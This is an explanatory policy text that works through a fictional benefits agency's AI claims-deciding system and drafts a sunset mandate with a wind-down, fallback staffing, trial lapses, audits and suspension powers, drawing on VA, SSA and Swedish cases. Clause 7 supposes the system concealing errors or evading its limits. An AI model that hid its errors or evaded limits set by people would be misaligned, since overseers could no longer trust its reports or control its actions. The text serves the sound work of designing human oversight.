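This example adds detail to the fictional benefits agency from earlier sections. The agency receives 20,000 claims a month, of which 6,000 are urgent because the claimants have no other income. An AI system sorts the evidence in each file and decides the claim. The agency still has 120 officers, who check samples of the system's decisions. If they decided claims instead, each could handle 60 a month unaided, or 90 if the system had sorted the files. The agency can train 15 more officers a month. It pays the system's supplier $50 a claim ($10 for sorting and $40 for deciding), or $1 million a month.

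Some agencies already give software part of such a mandate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software that can grant a monthly benefit to veterans' survivors without human involvement. It follows fixed rules and sends staff any claim it cannot grant. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the software granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that several states use AI to look for problems in food-aid cases.

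### If everything stops on one day

If the system loses both powers at once, 120 officers can decide 7,200 claims a month. They can cover all 6,000 urgent claims but only 1,200 of the 14,000 ordinary ones, so the backlog grows by 12,800 in the first month.

Each month's 15 new officers narrow the gap by 900 claims, but the backlog keeps growing for 15 months and peaks at 97,500, almost seven months' worth of ordinary claims. Everyone with an urgent claim still gets a decision, but a legislature would do a great deal to avoid such a backlog.

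### How long it takes to replace the system

The number of officers needed is the number of monthly claims divided by the number one officer can decide in a month. The length of the wind-down is the number of officers needed minus the number the agency already has, with the result divided by 15.

| What expires | Officers needed | Months, starting with 120 officers | Months, starting with 180 officers |
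|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding only | 222 | 7 | 3 |
| Deciding and sorting | 334 | 15 | 11 |

Letting the system keep sorting for longer saves eight months. This is consistent with the account of Paul Shute, a former VA official, who told the news outlet The War Horse that gathering and interpreting evidence took up most of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision was one of the quickest parts.

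The last column assumes a standing reserve of 60 extra officers, which costs 1,440 months of pay over a two-year mandate. If the agency instead trained those 60 in the four months before the sunset, it would pay for about 150 months and have the same number of officers on the day of the sunset. The standing reserve is worth the extra money only because the system might have to stop without warning.

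The training time is probably the least realistic of these figures. SSA OIG's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) examined the American state offices that decide federal disability claims. New examiners there typically train for a year, and it takes about two years before an office's output rises. Experienced staff often have to cut their own casework to teach them. In New Jersey, hiring alone typically takes nine months. The Social Security Advisory Board also puts the time to proficiency at more than two years (SSAB (2025)).

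Disability claims are unusually complex, and some files run to thousands of pages, so staff should need less training for a simpler benefit. But if training took a year, the seven-month wind-down would lengthen to about 18 months and the three-month one to about 14. The agency would have to start hiring about a year before the sunset, without knowing how the legislature would vote.

This would waste less money than it seems to. An average of 19 percent of disability examiners left each year between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, 42 of 222 officers would leave within a year, as many as the agency would have hired on top of its 180. If the legislature renewed the mandate after all, the agency could return to 180 by not replacing those who left.

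### The mandate, clause by clause

The mandate starts on 1 January 2028. The dates and limits below follow from the agency's own figures, so another drafter should copy the structure but recalculate the numbers.

> *1. Powers and dates.* The system may grant or refuse claims until 31 December 2029. It may sort the evidence in each file until 31 December 2031. It may not give claimants risk scores, change its own rules or handle any other benefit. The legislature votes on each power separately. Audits and rights of appeal continue after both dates.

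Sorting has the later expiry date because it is harder to replace and does less harm, provided the system does nothing more than sort. Sweden's social insurance agency used a system that gave applicants risk scores, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly. The clause bans such scores because a system that assigns them decides who comes under suspicion, even if it formally decides no claims.

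A more cautious drafter could copy the VA and let the system grant claims but not refuse them. If three in ten claims fail, officers would have to decide 6,000 a month. With sorted files, 67 officers could do this, and the work would keep them in practice. An agency with 120 officers would probably have enough staff for this option, but the calculations here leave it out for simplicity.

> *2. Default.* Each power ends on its expiry date unless the legislature has renewed it. An ordinary majority can restore it later. Six months before each expiry date, the agency reports how many officers it has, how many it would need, and which decisions no person sees.

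The last item in that report needs a rule, even though it may look obvious, because legislators can hardly decide whether to let a power lapse if they don't know that a machine has it. In 2022 Congress told the VA to explain how its computer plans would follow certain principles, one of which was that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA OIG found that neither the plan nor its later supplement disclosed that the system granted some claims without any human involvement.

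> *3. Wind-down.* From 1 January to 31 March 2030, the system may decide only ordinary claims, up to 3,800 in January, 2,450 in February and 1,100 in March. It takes them from the same queue as the officers, in order of arrival. The supplier must continue the service at the 2029 price per claim. The agency's access server enforces the limits. An auditor reports on 15 February.

A strict wind-down would give the system no new claims. That would leave 7,350 ordinary claims waiting by the end of March, so the clause lets the system decide only that many. Each month's limit is 20,000 claims minus the number the officers can decide, as their staff grows from 180 to 195 and then 210. In April there are 225 officers, enough to decide every claim. The shared queue stops anyone from giving the officers only the easy cases.

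The supplier's monthly income falls to $352,000 in January, $298,000 in February and $244,000 in March, then to $200,000 for sorting alone. Each amount is well below the $700,000 under the reform that the legislature offered earlier, so the supplier gains nothing by waiting.

> *4. Fallback.* The agency must employ at least 180 officers who can decide claims without the system. Whenever the system is unavailable or has lost its authority, they decide urgent claims first, within seven days. Anyone whose ordinary claim has waited 30 days receives a standard payment until an officer decides it. The fallback has its own budget and no end date. If the number of officers stays below 180 for two months, the legislature must vote on the system's power to decide.

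The time limits come from American food aid. According to the US Department of Agriculture, eligible households must receive benefits within seven days if they qualify for faster service and within 30 days otherwise. Some people who receive the standard payment will turn out not to qualify. If the payment were $400 a month and three in ten recipients were ineligible, then with 10,000 claims waiting, the agency would pay ineligible people $1.2 million a month and might never recover it.

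The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* offers some precedent for requiring a fallback. It requires federal departments to prepare continuity plans in case a higher-impact system becomes unavailable. It also requires a person to make the final decision where the impact is high, which might rule out this mandate. Because a department could have a continuity plan but no staff to carry it out, the clause in this example specifies a number of officers.

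The 60 extra officers will be hard to defend at budget time, because in a normal month they will seem to have little to do. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an Agriculture Department IT official on human supervision of AI tools: "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about IT security, but a benefits agency faces the same pressure. The compulsory vote at least makes the legislature notice when the reserve disappears.

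> *5. Extensions.* Only the legislature's audit committee may extend the wind-down. It may do so only once, and no later than 15 May 2030. The agency must show how many officers it has trained and when the rest will be ready. During the extension the system may decide at most 1,100 claims a month. The committee publishes the request and its reasons within a week.

This is enough for a moderate delay. Suppose the agency trains only ten officers a month instead of 15. About 1,350 claims are waiting at the end of March, and the agency starts April with 210 officers and a shortfall of 1,100 claims a month, which the extension covers. By 1 May it has 220 officers, two short of the target. If training goes much worse than this, ordinary claimants have to rely on the fallback.

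> *6. Trial lapses.* Before the mandate starts, an auditor measures how fast and how accurately officers decide claims unaided. In June 2028 the agency switches the system off for a week in a region with a tenth of the claims. It switches the system off everywhere for all of March 2029, its busiest month. The trial succeeds if officers decide every urgent claim within seven days and make no more errors than before the mandate. Nobody may change this standard after 1 January 2028.

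In the week-long trial, 18 officers would decide about 250 claims, enough to detect a slowdown of a fifth but not of a twentieth. In the month-long trial, 180 officers would decide 10,800 claims and leave about 9,200 ordinary ones for the system to clear in April. The results would arrive nine months before the sunset, in time to train up to 135 more officers.

The auditor has to judge the officers and the system by the same checklist. The VA's checklist for automated decisions was less demanding and left out some of the legal requirements for letters to claimants. The agency also may not change the standard, because if it could do so after seeing the results, it could make any system pass. The VA's manual used to require a long explanation of each decision, and the automated decisions almost never contained one. In March 2025, after the inspector general pointed this out, the department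 dropped the requirement for all decisions, though the inspector general agreed that a short explanation is often enough.

Wrong refusals need as much attention as wrong payments. Blake reports that most states with high error rates in food aid will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. One finance executive she quotes warns that stricter checks could save states money by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. So the auditor should also count the eligible people the system turned away.

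> *7. Immediate suspension.* The head of the agency or the auditor may immediately suspend all the system's powers if there is good evidence that it has concealed errors, evaded a limit or caused serious harm to claimants. They must publish their reasons within three days. The system's keys stop working everywhere, and clause 4 applies instead of clause 3. The order ends after 60 days unless the auditor confirms that the reasons still hold. When the order ends, the system may resume sorting, but it needs a vote before it can decide claims again.

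A suspension also stops the system from sorting claims, so 180 officers have to work unaided. After two months, about 17,500 ordinary claims would be waiting, which is less than a month's intake. Without the reserve, the backlog would be 24,700. If the system never came back, the backlog would peak at 51,700 after 11 months, roughly half the peak under the cliff edge.

Officers would also have to recheck what the system had already decided. After one year that would be 240,000 claims, which would take all 180 officers 22 months to redo even if they did nothing else. They should start with refusals, which may have left people without money, and check only a sample of the grants.

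The clause sets a fairly high bar because a lower one could do more harm than good. VA OIG estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 automated grants had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete list of evidence. Yet the evidence supported most of the grants, and VA OIG estimated that at least 2 percent had errors that led to improper payments. If any legal defect had been enough to suspend the system, survivors would have waited months longer for benefits they were entitled to. But an analyst had reported the incomplete lists in April 2020, and officials closed the report that month without fixing the problem. The head of the agency may not want to see a fault, so the auditor needs the same power to suspend the system.

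A Swedish case shows that an agency can stop using a system quickly when it wants to. In June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the social insurance agency's checks on parents who claim benefits for looking after sick children. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, IMY's decision to close the case, records that the agency replied on 5 September. According to Computer Weekly, the agency stopped using its selection system for those checks while the inquiry was open. That system was easier to give up than one that decides claims, because an agency can pay claims without a system that selects people for checks.

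### Four versions compared

For the two-part test, the mandate's supporters here are mainly the supplier.

| Version | What happens to claims | Can the legislature bear it? | What the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | 12,800 are waiting after a month and 97,500 at the peak | No | $1 million a month, but it does not expect a lapse |
| Flat automatic continuation | Nothing changes | Yes | Nothing |
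| Seven-month wind-down without a reserve or fallback | None wait if training goes to plan | Only if training goes to plan | $432,000 in the first month, rising to $800,000 a month |
| Full design | Few or none wait, and those who wait over 30 days get a standard payment | Yes | $648,000 in the first month, rising to $800,000 a month |

The third version might do for a minor grant that people can wait for, but not for money they live on. It passes the test on paper and saves the cost of the reserve, which makes it tempting, but it depends on how fast the agency can train officers. At only ten a month, the agency would end the seven months with 190 officers and a shortfall of 2,900 claims a month, with no rule for who should wait or what they live on meanwhile. The legislature would probably extend the wind-down, and the supplier could foresee this. The third version also makes no provision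 for a sudden loss of trust.

At $6,000 a month per officer, the reserve costs $360,000 a month, more than a third of the supplier's fee. A reserve of 30 officers would cost half as much but lengthen the wind-down from three months to five, which some legislatures might reasonably prefer.

The full design also has a weakness. Once the power to decide has lapsed, 225 officers depend on the supplier to sort their files. Without sorting, they could decide only 13,500 claims a month, so the supplier could threaten to stop unless the agency paid more. The original contract should fix the price of sorting until the end of 2031. Before then, the agency would also have 21 months after the wind-down ends to find another supplier, or to train the 109 extra officers it would need without one. Training takes about eight months.

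### If officers work a fifth more slowly

All these results depend on officers deciding 60 claims a month unaided, and they may decide fewer. The drop in the Polish colonoscopy study was about a fifth, by Sánchez's calculation, though Pedersen and colleagues found no drop in Norway. Output can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. SSA OIG reports that disability decisions per year of staff time fell by 21 percent between 2019 and 2023, while offices were losing experienced staff. Pending claims almost doubled, although slightly fewer people applied.

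If unaided speed falls by a fifth, each officer decides 48 claims a month. Officers with sorted files may still decide 90, or they may also slow down by a fifth, to 72.

| | 60 unaided, 90 with sorted files | 48 unaided, 90 with sorted files | 48 unaided, 72 with sorted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 120 officers can decide unaided | 7,200 | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| Months to replace deciding, no reserve | 7 | 7 | 11 |
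| Months to replace deciding, reserve of 60 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Months to replace both powers, no reserve | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The first row matters most because, at the slower speed, 120 officers can no longer cover the urgent claims, and each month 240 people with no other income would get no decision. That makes a cliff edge much harder to bear and gives the supplier a powerful argument for renewal. Yet just five more officers would close that gap. The reserve of 60 raises unaided capacity to 8,640 claims a month, enough for urgent claims to rise by more than 40 percent.

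In the last column, the three-month wind-down is too short. On 1 April the agency would have 225 officers when it needed 278, and the limited extension would not make up the difference. The backlog of ordinary claims would grow to about 19,000, roughly one month's intake, by the end of July before it began to shrink. With urgent claims covered and standard payments for the others, a legislature could probably accept that. It would be better to discover the shortfall in the March 2029 trial and train the 53 missing officers, which takes four months, before the sunset.

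### A reviewer's checklist

- Has anyone measured how fast staff work without the system, or is the figure an estimate?
- If every power stopped tomorrow, could present staff cover the urgent work at four-fifths of their normal speed?
- When must hiring begin for the replacement to be ready, and does the mandate provide the money by then?
- What would the supplier earn in the first month after the sunset, and is that less than under the toughest renewal on offer?
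- What is the longest the system could go on deciding without a vote? In the mandate above it is four and a half months.
- After the first power lapses, how much does the agency depend on the ones that remain?
- Do legislators know which decisions no person sees?
- Does the auditor hold the system and the staff to the same standard, and can anyone change that standard halfway through?
- Who can suspend the system today, and who would decide tomorrow's urgent claims?
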